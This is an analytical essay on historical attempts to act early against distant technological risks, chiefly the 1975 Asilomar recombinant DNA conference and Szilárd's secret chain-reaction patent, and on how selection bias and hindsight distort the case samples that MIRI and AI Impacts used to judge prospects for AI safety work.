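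Berg, Watson and Singer also noticed that scientists would admit the risks of other people's work but not of their own. Pollack included himself in this. He said he was free to worry about Berg's experiment because his own career did not depend on it, and that when it does, "a shade comes over your eyes".

Tactics also shaped the recommendations. Baltimore explained that the 1974 committee had gone easier on experiments with animal DNA partly because the case against them was vaguer and colleagues would have been harder to persuade. That was sensible if the aim was to get any moratorium, but it means the committee based its requests on what other scientists would accept as well as on the danger. An indefinite halt would have been much harder for them to accept than a seven-month pause. A laboratory worker falling ill would probably have been enough to bring about an indefinite halt, but a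 shared feeling that the risk was moderately high, without any such evidence, probably would not have been.

### Safer laboratories and an uncertain gain in trust

The clearest benefit was that biochemists learned to handle germs more safely. Church thinks the new emphasis on physical containment helped most with natural diseases such as Ebola and Lassa fever, which were always more dangerous than anything the biologists of 1975 were making. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the conference influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories worldwide still use.

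Berg believed that the scientists also won public trust by raising the alarm themselves and giving up their own experiments. If so, that trust took some years to appear. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations after the conference, in which opponents of the research drafted bills in Congress and asked courts to forbid it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned such research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for three months, then extended the ban to six months and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. An official at the National Science Foundation recalled Singer saying that she would not touch another public policy issue for a hundred years. The backlash might have been worse if an outsider had exposed the risk, but there is no way to check this.

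Baltimore also told Grace that worry about weapons made with recombinant DNA probably drew attention away from natural germs, which he thinks would still make more effective weapons because people already know their effects. Neither he nor Grace could say how large this shift in attention was.

### Whether avoiding legislation was a success

Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA research. MIRI says only that the conference "plausibly averted regulation". In 1995 Berg and Singer attributed the absence of a law to the scientists' openness and prudence. In a later interview, Berg recalled a senator calling the research the most dangerous work ever undertaken in the country and proposing to ban it. He said the founding of Genentech, an early biotechnology company, and its first sale of shares "obliterated the concerns". Both explanations may be partly right. The guidelines could have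 delayed a law until politicians saw an industry they did not want to harm.

From the scientists' point of view, this was a success. They had written the rules themselves, and the NIH could relax them as the fears faded, which is usually harder to do with a statute. Because the danger turned out not to be real, that flexibility saved a lot of unnecessary effort.

But flexibility is worth less when a danger is real, and an American law could have covered privately funded work, which the guidelines did not. According to Distillations, Britain, France and Germany wrote the rules into law. People also disagree about who should decide. Those who think experts should judge technical risks will be glad that Congress stayed out, while those who think the people exposed to a risk should have a say in it will see that as a loss, even though no one was hurt. Grace did not try to settle whether such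 research is better left unregulated, so she does not count the lack of a law as a benefit to society as a whole.

### The narrow agenda and the narrow guest list

Krimsky objected to the guest list as well as the narrow agenda. Most participants came from fields that would gain from the research. Few came from the health sciences, and nobody represented environmental interests. He suggested that the organisers could have asked professional associations in medicine and immunology for nominations, or invited anyone to submit papers on the risks. He thought they did neither because they feared losing control of the issues. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), similarly criticised the meeting for dealing with "the means, not the ends".

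Berg and Baltimore replied that the conference worked because they had kept it to scientific questions. They contrasted this with research on embryonic stem cells, where several conferences reached no agreement because people disagreed about when life begins. Cobb, who is critical of the exclusions, told Distillations that the scientists would have talked "crap" about ethics because they had no training in it.

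This is a good defence of a short agenda, but the remaining questions were not purely scientific, as Capron told the conference on its last evening. Biologists can estimate how likely a germ is to escape, but how much risk the public should bear for the sake of the research is an ethical judgement. The participants made that judgement every time they assigned an experiment to a level of containment.

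Other critics objected to how much power the five organisers had. The organisers were ready to issue their statement without a vote, and they went on editing it after the vote was held. One participant, Ephraim Anderson, said that people had voted for a document whose contents they did not precisely know. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist, thought the final version differed from the draft in several significant respects. Some members of the working group on plasmids were angry about the strictest rules, and the organisers refused to publish the group's full report because it might look like a minority report. Berg replied that the organisers owed the National Academy of Sciences their own recommendations and had only to listen to the participants. The lopsided vote suggests that they had listened fairly well, but it is not evidence that participants supported the later changes.

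### Self-interest and the patent

Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent the conference an open letter that compared the event to asking the tobacco industry to limit the manufacture of cigarettes. Fear of government control was a strong motive, and Brenner repeatedly warned the others that politicians would step in if they did nothing. Grace notes that this fear gave the scientists a reason to restrain themselves, but also a reason to look more united and more in control than they were.

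Hardly anyone at the conference knew how much money was at stake. A few weeks earlier, Berg had learned that Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method of copying genes. According to Distillations, he was furious because reporters could now say that the scientists were lifting the moratorium to get rich. He kept the news to himself. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) puts the eventual revenue at about $255 million, shared between the universities and the inventors.

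The patent is poor evidence that the conference was a scheme for profit. Berg had no part in the invention, and Cohen and Boyer, who stood to gain from it, were among the conference's harshest critics. But the participants and the press were judging whether scientists could be trusted to regulate themselves, and Berg withheld a fact plainly relevant to that judgment.

### What seemed to make agreement possible

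Participants and historians have offered many explanations for why the scientists managed to agree.

The small size of the field is one of the more convincing explanations for why the moratorium held. Berg and his colleagues knew nearly everyone who could do the experiments, so a public letter and some telephone calls were enough to stop them. The astronomer Martin Rees argued in 2003 that a voluntary consensus had become far harder to reach because the community had grown and commercial competition had intensified. The funders' power mattered later. Nobody enforced the moratorium, so a short pause evidently did not require the funders' support, but rules that laboratories had to follow for years probably did.

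The lawyers' session seems to have done a lot to produce a decision. Capron recalls that at dinner the day before, Singer and her husband Daniel, a lawyer who helped organise the session, asked him to shake people up. Another speaker, Roger Dworkin, told the scientists that federal law required a workplace free from hazards, not reasonably free, and that any lawsuit might go to a jury of "experts in nothing". The threat of being sued worked, though Sinsheimer was dismayed, with some reason, that his colleagues responded to it and not to the thought of giving someone cancer.

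About 16 journalists also attended, on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended. Berg thought their presence kept the conference from looking like a secret meeting whose conclusions everyone else had to live with. The journalists made many of the scientists nervous, and Cohen used his hat to hide his face from a photographer.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* arrives at a similar list from six cases, including Asilomar and the physicists' campaign of 1939. Self-governance seems more likely when the risk is salient, the field is small, the government may otherwise step in, and journals and respected scientists support it. These conditions are plausible, but six cases are too few to show which matter most. They also concern only whether people try to govern themselves, not whether they succeed.

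### Later Asilomars

Other fields have copied the conference, with mixed results. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, law professor Hank Greely looks for later cases in which scientists called for a moratorium and then met to decide what to do.

The closest parallel Greely found was a five-day meeting in 2010, also at Asilomar, where nearly 200 experts discussed how to cool the planet deliberately, for example by making it reflect more sunlight. They recommended principles such as openness and public involvement, but apparently no moratorium. Scientists almost universally rejected the cloning of human babies without holding a comparable meeting. In 2014 the American government, not scientists themselves, stopped funding some experiments that might make viruses more dangerous. Greely concluded that there were too few examples to say whether the method works.

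Scientists called for a moratorium on editing human genes in ways that children would inherit. A series of international summits followed, and Cobb reports that they eventually opposed the practice. The summits did not stop He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher who announced in 2018 the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 and agreed on a list of principles. When the institute that organised the meeting called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, no leading company stopped.

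In 1974 scientists asked for something narrow and temporary from colleagues who mostly knew one another and depended on the same funder. The later efforts usually lacked at least one of these advantages. That may explain the difference, although with so few cases it is easy to find an explanation that fits.

### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers tried to correct the faults that critics had found in the 1975 conference by inviting social scientists, activists, members of Indigenous communities and many younger researchers, and by putting biological weapons on the agenda. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that campaigners still challenged the democratic legitimacy of anything the meeting might propose.

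The wider guest list and agenda made agreement much harder, and the participants produced no single statement. Over the next three months they drafted separate documents, called "entreaties", and published any that at least a tenth of them endorsed. Twenty-seven passed, including a renewed condemnation of biological weapons. In 1975, by contrast, no more than a handful of participants had voted against any part of the organisers' statement. Some contentious subjects still received little or no discussion, including the genetic engineering of human beings and research that makes viruses more dangerous. Cobb, who took part, says the organisers had not wanted these gaps.

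Cobb's main lesson from both meetings is that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, because once large financial interests are involved it is too late to restrict it much. Berg had said something similar in 2008, and his account of how Genentech changed minds in Congress supports this view. It is less clear that early debate would have led to better decisions about recombinant DNA, since the senators who wanted to ban it were wrong about the danger.

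The meeting also exposed a limit of the original guidelines. In *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, Marken argues that people left the 1975 conference equating safety with physical containment. Containment doesn't help with organisms meant for release, such as the engineered, nitrogen-fixing bacteria that American farmers now use on millions of acres. Marken helped run several hours of discussion on how to measure the risks of such releases. Someone asked whether the Environmental Protection Agency already had a framework for this and was told that it did not.

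## How the cases were chosen, and whether hindsight chose them

Grace cautioned that, in studying Asilomar, she had assessed actions already known to be important, and that caution applies to the whole inquiry. A sample chosen by outcome misstates how often such efforts succeed. MIRI's published emails show where hindsight influenced the choice of cases.

### Where the candidates came from

Three of the first four cases came from a passage meant to show that foresight can work. Muehlhauser and Sinick's emails include the passage, which Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had drafted for the paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that "mere mortals" had sometimes reasoned usefully about the future with little data, and gave Szilárd, Arrhenius and Rasmussen as examples. Anyone making that argument will naturally leave out the people who reasoned badly.

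The fourth case, *The Limits to Growth*, had the opposite reputation, as a failed prophecy of doom. When Sinick's first impression of it was poor, Muehlhauser suggested looking for examples that seemed more likely to have succeeded in influencing a distant event. That is close to asking for cases to be chosen by hindsight, though he had a reasonable motive. If even the most promising cases turned out not to be successes, proposition P, that targeted action hardly ever improves a distant event, would look strong.

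On 28 June 2013 he sent a longer list, which included China's one-child policy, plans for deflecting asteroids, the Green Revolution in farming, and cryptography. He also asked Sinick to skim the history of transformative breakthroughs, such as the transistor, for people who had tried to shape events 30 years away. Such a search can find only people who anticipated technologies that were later developed.

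By 9 July the two men had eleven candidates, and readers of LessWrong offered about twenty more. Several of these were failures that a list of famous successes would miss. The major navies treated the ram as a main battleship weapon for about 30 years, but it sank hardly any enemy ironclads. Albania spent billions of dollars on bunkers against an invasion that never came. In the 1830s the preacher William Miller predicted that Jesus would return in 1843, and his followers distributed millions of copies of their publications.

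Sinick replied to many of the suggestions and asked how many people Miller had moved to act. But the published emails contain no study of the rams, the bunkers or the Millerites. He ended the correspondence once he had dealt with the candidates he and Muehlhauser had thought of themselves. Studying the failures that readers suggested would have been an easy way to correct the sample.

### The cases Sinick dropped

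Sinick gave up on several cases because he could not tell what the action had achieved.

One case was China's one-child policy. Sinick found that Chinese women had an average of 5.9 children in 1970 and 2.63 in 1980, so most of the fall came before the policy could have had much effect. The average later dropped to 1.63, but it might have dropped nearly as far without the policy. Smaller families had more money to invest in each child, but the policy also led to human rights violations and left many men with little prospect of finding a wife. Sinick guessed that it had done more harm than good, based on what he called very superficial considerations. He expected the answer to remain unclear however long he worked on it.

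The example of the Ford Foundation's work in India came from the economist Lant Pritchett. In a conversation with GiveWell that MIRI quotes, Pritchett said that the foundation had set up a think tank ten years before India's 1991 financial crisis, and that it had influenced most of the people who brought the country through the crisis. For those ten years the think tank had seemed to achieve nothing. Pritchett put the gain to India in the trillions of dollars. Sinick asked him for papers on the subject, but Pritchett knew of none and had heard the story from people involved. Another researcher Sinick contacted did not reply.

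Sinick also looked at American efforts to win the Cold War decades later, for example by improving the education of gifted children. He thought these efforts had probably done a lot of good, but he could not connect them to the war's outcome.

Dropping cases because they are hard to judge may affect the sample in much the same way as dropping failures. An effort with mixed results, or none, is harder to trace than a clean success because it tends to get lost among everything else that was happening. P also implies that many targeted actions will do about as much harm as good, and the one-child policy may be an example. Sinick noted that the expected value of this targeted intervention might be positive or negative, but MIRI's summary put it among the cases that needed many more hours.

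The Ford Foundation's think tank and the education of gifted children were also the two candidates closest to broad interventions, which Muehlhauser thought might be better if P is true. Without these cases, the inquiry had almost nothing to compare targeted work with.

Sinick had a weaker reason for excluding another group of cases, which came from the writer Kaj Sotala's history of scientists who hid discoveries for fear of how armies would use them. Sinick thought that John Napier and Robert Boyle might have delayed some weapons by 30 years or more, but only because so few people did science in their day. He thought that in modern science somebody else soon makes the same discovery, so he considered the later cases irrelevant. He thus judged whether secrecy works before studying the cases. If hiding a discovery hardly ever delays it, the scientists who tried are evidence for P and belong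 in the sample. He had a better reason to exclude some of Sotala's other cases, the campaigns against dangerous weapons, because the campaigners were responding to a present danger.

### Why Szilárd came back

Sinick dismissed Szilárd in one short email on 22 June 2013, and Muehlhauser agreed 80 minutes later. Less than a year later, Grace interviewed Wellerstein about Szilárd, and in October 2015 MIRI published 72 pages on Szilárd.

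When MIRI announced the two long reports, it gave each subject's reputation for success as the reason for studying it. Choosing cases this way is useful for checking whether those reputations are deserved, but the resulting cases are poor evidence of how often people succeed.

Neither announcement explains why MIRI changed its mind about Szilárd. The most likely reason is that the question had changed. Sinick was looking for an impressive prediction and thought Szilárd's was obvious. By 2015 Grace wanted to know whether the features that make AI safety work look unpromising are really so rare among successful efforts. Szilárd's patent has most of those features, whether or not the prediction behind it was impressive.

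### The AI Impacts list as a sample

AI Impacts used a better rule for its 2016 page. It included cases that fitted the six characteristics fairly well and put off asking whether they had succeeded. But all four of its examples concern nuclear weapons. Three are things Szilárd did: the secret patent, the secrecy campaign of 1939–40 and the letter to Roosevelt. The fourth is H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*.

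The four entries are not independent. Szilárd had read the novel and, according to a biographical sketch quoted by the blogger Althouse (2014), said it made a great impression on him. If his judgement was unusually good, or he was unusually lucky, that would affect three of the four entries. AI Impacts also applied most of its assessment of the patent to the later efforts, reasoning that the problem was the same. But neither later effort was early action, so they should not be on the list.

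Wells published the novel in 1914, 18 years before anyone discovered the neutron. The bombs in it are small and burn indefinitely, leaving old battlefields uninhabitable. AI Impacts guessed that he expected such weapons to be many decades away, so the book is an unusually early case. The danger was new, and most scientists did not believe in it.

AI Impacts was less sure that the book was an attempt to reduce the danger. Wells may have written the novel for its own sake, or only to comment on the prospect, or to use it for other political purposes. AI Impacts still called it a moderately good example, which seems generous. Even if Wells meant the book as a warning, its best-known effect was on Szilárd, and it is hard to say whether that made the world safer.

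The book also shows how hindsight gets into a list. If no one had ever built atomic bombs, nobody looking for cases of early action would think of a 1914 novel about them. A reader replying to the list that Muehlhauser and Sinick posted suggested searching old science fiction for details that were daring when written and now seem ordinary, and for failed predictions, which still sound weird. This would help because someone could write down every forecast in Wells's novels before checking any of them, and the atomic bombs would then be one entry among many.

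Later researchers have returned to the same cases. Asilomar and the physicists of 1939 are two of the six cases of self-governance that the Center on Long-Term Risk found. Studying them again may improve the analysis, but it does not add new cases.

### The objection of July 2013

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about risks from AI, raised the problem of selection soon after Sinick posted the list of eleven. He wrote that many of the cases "are known because of their prescience or impact", so the ratio of successes to failures among them was almost meaningless. He added that systematic differences between the successes and the failures might still be interesting. Another reader, John Maxwell, expected any such list to contain too many correct predictions, because correct predictions are associated with better-known issues. A third reader, who posted as terrymac, compared listing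 successful predictions to picking out ten coin flips that came up heads and marvelling at the result.

Sinick replied that "meaningless" was too strong and asked Shulman what selection effect he had in mind. In any case, Sinick wrote, he and Muehlhauser were not simply counting successes and failures. Shulman had already said he did not mean to accuse them of that.

The emails support Sinick, since he never calculated a success rate. But P, the claim that targeted action *hardly ever* works, is about a rate. Even without counting, a researcher can form an impression from a dozen stories of how often such action succeeds, and selection will distort that impression just as it distorts a count.

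Shulman mentioned two ways for a case to become famous. We may remember a forecast because it came true, which makes forecasters look too reliable, or an action because it had an impact, which makes action look too effective. Arrhenius is in the sample only because of his forecast, since hardly anyone acted on it, so his case does little to exaggerate how well action works.

### How far memory can distort a success rate

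Suppose people make 100 efforts of some kind and 20 succeed. If historians remember half of the successes but only 5 per cent of the failures, the record contains 10 successes and 4 failures. A reader would then see a success rate of 71 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

Hindsight can also make successes look rarer than they were. When someone prevents a disaster, there is nothing to see afterwards, and people may take the warning for a false alarm. Suppose there were 80 failures and 20 successes. If historians remember half of the failures and only 5 per cent of the successes, the record contains 40 failures and one success, so the success rate appears to be about 2 per cent instead of 20.

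The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, the number of successes for each failure:

odds in the record = true odds × (a / b)

where *a* is the share of successes that people remember and *b* is the share of failures. Only the ratio of the two matters. For a true success rate of 20 per cent, it has these effects.

| How readily people remember successes, compared with failures | Success rate in the record |
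|---|---|
| 10 times as readily | 71% |
| 3 times as readily | 43% |
| Equally | 20% |
| One third as readily | 8% |
| One tenth as readily | 2% |

This answers Sinick's question fairly well. Remembering successes three times as readily as failures is enough to more than double the apparent success rate, so the selection effect does not have to be very strong. "Almost meaningless" is a fair description unless someone can estimate that ratio.

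Nobody has estimated this bias for early action, and even its direction is unclear. One reader suggested the year 2000 problem as a case. Programmers repaired old software that stored years as two digits and might have failed at the turn of the century, and little went wrong. The repairs may have prevented serious trouble, or most of them may have been unnecessary, and people who remember the episode disagree about which.

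Comparing successes with failures, as Shulman suggested, is safer than counting them, but it can still mislead. Suppose 100 efforts have the backing of famous scientists and 100 do not, and the backing makes no difference, so 20 succeed in each group. Suppose also that historians remember all the successes, half of the failures that involved famous scientists, and 5 per cent of the other failures. The record would then contain 20 successes among 60 efforts with famous backers and 20 among 24 without them, so famous backing would look like a serious handicap.

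Medical researchers face a similar problem when they compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of people who do not. They deliberately choose people by outcome, which can work if they include both groups and a person's habits do not affect the chance of being chosen. MIRI's cases meet neither condition well, because few of them are clear failures and fame affected which ones people thought of.

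### What political scientists say about choosing by outcome

Political scientists have argued about this for decades, because they often want to explain rare events such as revolutions. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, took three highly regarded studies and retested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to the outcome. Each time she reached a different conclusion. One argument was that poor countries grow faster when their governments keep trade unions weak. This seemed to fit fast growers such as South Korea and Taiwan, but she found little sign of it across developing countries in general.

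The lesson from Geddes applies to stories about foresight. Szilárd was a stubborn outsider whom most of his colleagues ignored, but his case alone can't show that we should listen to such people. We would also need to know how many stubborn outsiders were wrong, which is hard to find out because hardly anyone writes books about them.

Scholars who work with case studies have accepted part of this criticism and resisted the rest. In *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996), David Collier and James Mahoney argue that such scholars should worry about selection bias even if they don't want to generalise. One danger they describe is "complexification based on extreme cases". Someone who studies only extraordinary events will probably find extraordinary combinations of causes, and may build an explanation far more complicated than ordinary cases need. Explanations of Asilomar's success may have this problem.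 Participants and historians credit many different causes, and nobody can show from a single case that any of them was unnecessary.

Collier and Mahoney also think that debates about selection bias sometimes stall because people disagree about what outcome the researcher is trying to explain. That matters here because whether the sample is biased towards success depends on how success is defined. If success means an agreement that scientists kept, MIRI chose a successful case in Asilomar. But if it means preventing harm, Asilomar was neither a success nor a failure, because there was probably no harm to prevent.

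Another complication is that researchers always have other cases in mind. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, call these background cases and point out that they blur the line between a case and the population around it. Grace judged how novel the danger at Asilomar was partly by comparing it with species brought from other continents, and how complicated the forecast was by comparing it with climate change. She did not study introduced species or climate change the way she studied Asilomar, but they influenced her verdict, so a reader checking the sample has to consider them too.

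### What a biased sample can still show

The case studies can still be useful despite this. Grace's reason for looking into Szilárd's patent does not affect whether the patent kept anything from the Germans. When people cite a story as proof that foresight works, it is worth checking whether the story is true, and its fame is then the right reason to choose it.

But we should expect famous cases to usually look less extreme on a closer look, because an extreme reputation is often partly due to luck or careless retelling. The first four cases roughly follow this pattern. *The Limits to Growth* turned out better than its reputation, while Arrhenius's figure for warming and Szilárd's patent turned out worse. This pattern is a good reason to distrust anecdotes, but it is weak evidence about whether early action works.

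A single case can also show that something is possible. A reader, James Miller, nominated Constantine's choice of Constantinople as his capital because it was easy to defend, and called it perhaps history's most successful example of steering distant events. Sinick thought it was too old to matter for AI. Miller answered that age should be irrelevant if the question is whether our species can carry out such plans. He was right about that, although he was unsure of the facts and a strong city wall is useful against all sorts of enemies. But Sinick was also right that a fourth-century case is a poor guide to how often such plans succeed now. Since P allows for rare exceptions, even a perfect example would refute only the stronger claim that targeted action never works.

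Researchers can also trace causes within a case regardless of how it was selected. The timing of the German letters of April 1939 is good evidence that the French paper prompted them, whether historians studied that month because it was famous or picked it at random. But selection does undermine the generalization from "publication alerted Germany in 1939" to "publication usually alerts rivals".

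A biased sample is also good evidence when the finding goes against the bias. If someone collects only the best-known successes and most of them turn out not to be successes, the average effort is unlikely to have done better. This argument supports P less than it might, because most of these cases were not really attempts to steer a distant event, and their failures therefore do not count against such attempts.

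Ord (2022) advises readers to treat the story of the atomic bomb as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land", not as a map. It may help us notice dangers or strategies we had not thought of. This seems right, and for that purpose an unusual case may be more useful than a typical one.

### Hindsight within a case

Hindsight could affect even fairly chosen cases, because researchers who know how a story ended find it hard to judge what people could have known earlier. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Those he told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than other readers did, and thought the facts pointing towards it were more relevant. The effect remained when he asked people to answer as if they did not know the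 outcome.

Hindsight matters most when judging whether a forecast was reasonable. In 2013, 68 years after atomic bombs became public knowledge, Sinick called the destructive potential of a chain reaction "pretty obvious". Someone who knows about fission will also notice the word "uranium" in Szilárd's first application and may pass over the dineutrons. Hindsight may also have distorted Szilárd's own memory of 1933.

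The best protection against hindsight is evidence from before the outcome. Fermi's 1939 estimate that a chain reaction had a 10 per cent chance comes from Szilárd's memoirs, which are less reliable than letters or minutes. If someone had written the estimate down at the time, it would be better evidence than any later opinion about what physicists should have expected. A historian could also remove the names and dates from Szilárd's applications, mix them with others from the same years, and ask physicists which ideas deserved funding. This would work better for less famous inventions, because most physicists would recognise a chain reaction.

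### Choosing cases by resemblance

Researchers can decide what a relevant case looks like and then search for matches, instead of asking which efforts succeeded. MIRI tried this in a companion project, summarised in *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013). Sinick and Muehlhauser listed six ways a past problem could resemble artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly any mental work a person can. For example, the threat should arrive at a somewhat unpredictable time, the world should have little experience of it, and policy-makers should have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.

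They used these tests to reject climate change, partly because its harms fall mainly on poor people rather than policy-makers. They rejected solar storms because the damage was too small. Even the highest estimate they found, $30 billion a year, comes to $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion. Smallpox eradication was also a poor match, since the disease had been around for millennia. The financial crisis seemed similar enough to AGI to give them a small reason to worry about how policy-makers would cope.

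The tests made the choices easier to criticise, but they did not remove the influence of hindsight. People remember the 2008 financial crisis because policy-makers failed. A crisis that regulators prevented would not have come to mind as a candidate. One of the cases the two men saved for later was how often dictators lose power or their lives through their own "unforced errors", which includes only errors that ended in failure. A fairer version would also count how often dictators make such errors and get away with them.

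AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) was broader. AI Impacts searched for leads online, asked friends and colleagues, and offered a bounty. Rick Korzekwa then spent about half an hour on each of 20 cases and scored them from 0 to 10 on how well they matched a list much like the six characteristics, plus the severity of the threat. The final score was a weighted average in which the number of years in advance had a weight of 20 out of 44 and the lack of feedback had 10.

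Szilárd scored highest, at 7.24, ahead of all the new cases, and Asilomar scored 5.70. But the scores were very rough. More than half of the cases had a plausible upper score above 7.24, so a longer investigation might well have put a different case first.

The closest rival, at 7.11, was Alexander Fleming's warning in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use of penicillin could make microbes resistant to it. Doctors had already reported penicillin-resistant staphylococci in the early 1940s, but AI Impacts thought Fleming had spoken more than 20 years before anyone documented such bacteria. Years in advance made up almost half of the score, so Fleming's should be a good deal lower.

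The survey included efforts based on bad forecasts, such as preparations for a religious apocalypse and Paul Ehrlich's campaign against population growth. AI Impacts rated both as poor subjects for further research, partly because the gap between forecast and reality would make them harder to learn from. It also counted a known outcome as a point in favour of studying a case. Both preferences are understandable when time is short, but they let hindsight influence which cases were chosen for further study. Cases where people acted on false forecasts are important evidence for anyone deciding whether to act on a forecast.

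### Sampling without hindsight

A more reliable approach is to choose the warnings before finding out what happened. Muehlhauser tried something like this for forecasts after he moved to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how far to trust predictions in its grantmaking. In his 2019 report, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he complained that most arguments on the subject were anecdotal, with optimists listing a few forecasts that look prescient and skeptics listing a few that failed badly.

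He commissioned a study of at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. He chose the source documents by skimming them quickly against stated criteria, none of which concerned whether the forecasts came true. The authors had to be trying to say which events were more likely, and to expect a future somewhat different from the present. Ideally, they had also written for a serious audience and shown some awareness of how difficult forecasting is.

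The results were still hard to use, because old forecasts are often too vague to check. In 1964 someone predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they would have to be. Most forecasters did not say how confident they were. The study also treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1978 someone predicted that 55.2 per cent of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5 per cent, but the study marked the forecast as wrong because the figure had already reached 55 per cent in 1985.

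Tetlock avoided many of these problems by writing the questions himself. He asked experts, for instance, whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget, so he knew how often a random guess would be right. According to Open Philanthropy's figures, experts' stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead, and about 16 for longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead. When he published in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. His method also measures only how well people predict. To test P, we would need a similar list of things people *did* because of a forecast.

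In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a study by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner of 88 cases in which critics claimed that regulators had acted against a danger that was not real. Hansen and Tickner judged only four to be false alarms. This is a strong reason to doubt the critics' examples, but it does not show that false alarms are rare among warnings in general. The cases came from people arguing against precaution, and their list would not have included warnings that everyone ignored and forgot.

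Even a fairly small unbiased sample would be useful. If 4 out of 20 randomly chosen efforts succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent. That range is wide, but it would be enough to reject a rate of one in a hundred. AI Impacts looked at 20 cases in 10 to 20 hours. Judging whether each had succeeded would take far longer, as Grace's two reports show, and obscure cases will have fewer documents than famous ones.

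One place to look for cases is the secret weapon patents that inventors such as Szilárd assigned to the British government. If the files survive, a historian could take every such patent from the 1930s and find out what became of each weapon and whether the secrecy made any difference. Szilárd's patent would then count no more than one for a weapon that never worked. Wellerstein calls such patents unusual, so the list might be short enough to work through. The files may be hard to find, though, since the government could not find Szilárd's.

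## What the cases have in common, and what follows for AI

The table compares the main cases. "How far ahead" gives the time the forecaster expected before the danger arrived or, if nobody recorded a date, the time that actually passed.

| Case | Was the forecast right? | How far ahead | What people did | Immediate aim met? | Harm reduced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius on warming, 1896 | Mechanism yes, speed and effects no | 3,000 years for a doubling | Almost nothing | – | No |
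| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | Too early to tell | Up to 100 years | Published a book urging an end to growth | No | Unknown |
| Wiener on unemployment, 1949 | Not on timing | 10–20 years | Warned a union and managers | No | No such harm occurred |
| Rasmussen on reactors, 1975 | Partly | 4 years | Estimated the risk | Yes, but regulators made little use of it at first | Probably, after 1979 |
| Szilárd's patent, 1934 | Yes on the chain reaction, no on materials | 11 years | Patented it in secret | Document stayed secret, but raised no money | Apparently not |
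| Fission secrecy, 1939–40 | Yes on the bomb, no on Germany's progress | 5–6 years | Withheld papers | No in 1939, mostly in 1940 | Probably not much |
| Letter to Roosevelt, 1939 | Same as above | 6 years | Asked for official support | Yes | Doubtful |
| Asilomar, 1974–75 | No | Experiments already possible | Halted research, then wrote rules | Yes | Not the feared harm, but laboratories became safer |

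*The Limits to Growth*, Wiener's approach to the unions and Szilárd's patent all concerned something that people may have thought was fifteen or more years away. None of the three clearly reduced harm. That is very little evidence for proposition P, the claim that highly targeted action can hardly ever improve a specific distant event. Even if half of all such efforts succeeded, three chosen at random would all fail one time in eight. Hindsight also influenced the choice of these three.

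### Patterns and exceptions

Most of the forecasters understood the mechanism better than its timing or effects. Arrhenius was right that warming follows the logarithm of carbon dioxide, but he was wrong about how fast people would burn coal and whether they would welcome the result. Even Szilárd partly fits this pattern. He predicted that atomic bombs could play a critical role in the war with Germany, which MIRI counts as a success, but that war ended before anyone had one. Timing is harder to predict because it depends on what people choose to burn or pay for, and not only on physics. The biologists of 1974 are an exception, since they knew which experiments were possible but were wrong about the danger.

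Voluntary restraint was fragile when one group could undo it. Joliot refused to withhold publication in 1939, so the neutron results appeared in print and everyone else's silence became nearly useless. If ten groups each independently have a 90 per cent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all ten keep it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With three groups it is 73 per cent. The moratorium on recombinant DNA was less fragile. Soviet scientists may have broken it, but that did not give anyone else the dangerous organisms. Some leaks also did little damage, such as the 1940 paper on neptunium, the element before plutonium.

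The standing of the people asking seems to have mattered a lot among scientists. British physicists received Szilárd's proposal coolly in 1935, but American physicists accepted a review committee under the National Research Council in 1940, though the war had also changed physicists' minds. Hardly any biologist defied Berg's committee. Standing counted for much less with governments. In 1944 Niels Bohr, one of the most respected physicists alive, met both Churchill and Roosevelt and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project, hoping to prevent an arms race. Within weeks of his meeting with Roosevelt, the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched.

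Several efforts had side effects at least as important as their intended effects. Asilomar's clearest benefit was safer handling of ordinary germs. The physicists' self-censorship grew into a system of state secrecy that most of them had not wanted. This pattern is partly an artefact, because if a danger turns out not to exist, the intended benefit is zero and any side effect exceeds it. Szilárd's patent had hardly any effects of either kind.

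### The argument that AI safety work will fail

The pessimistic argument that AI Impacts considered runs as follows:

1. AI safety work has the six characteristics: novelty, low scientific concern, complex prediction, a specific solution, low feedback and early action.
2. Efforts with these characteristics rarely succeed.
3. So AI safety work will probably fail.

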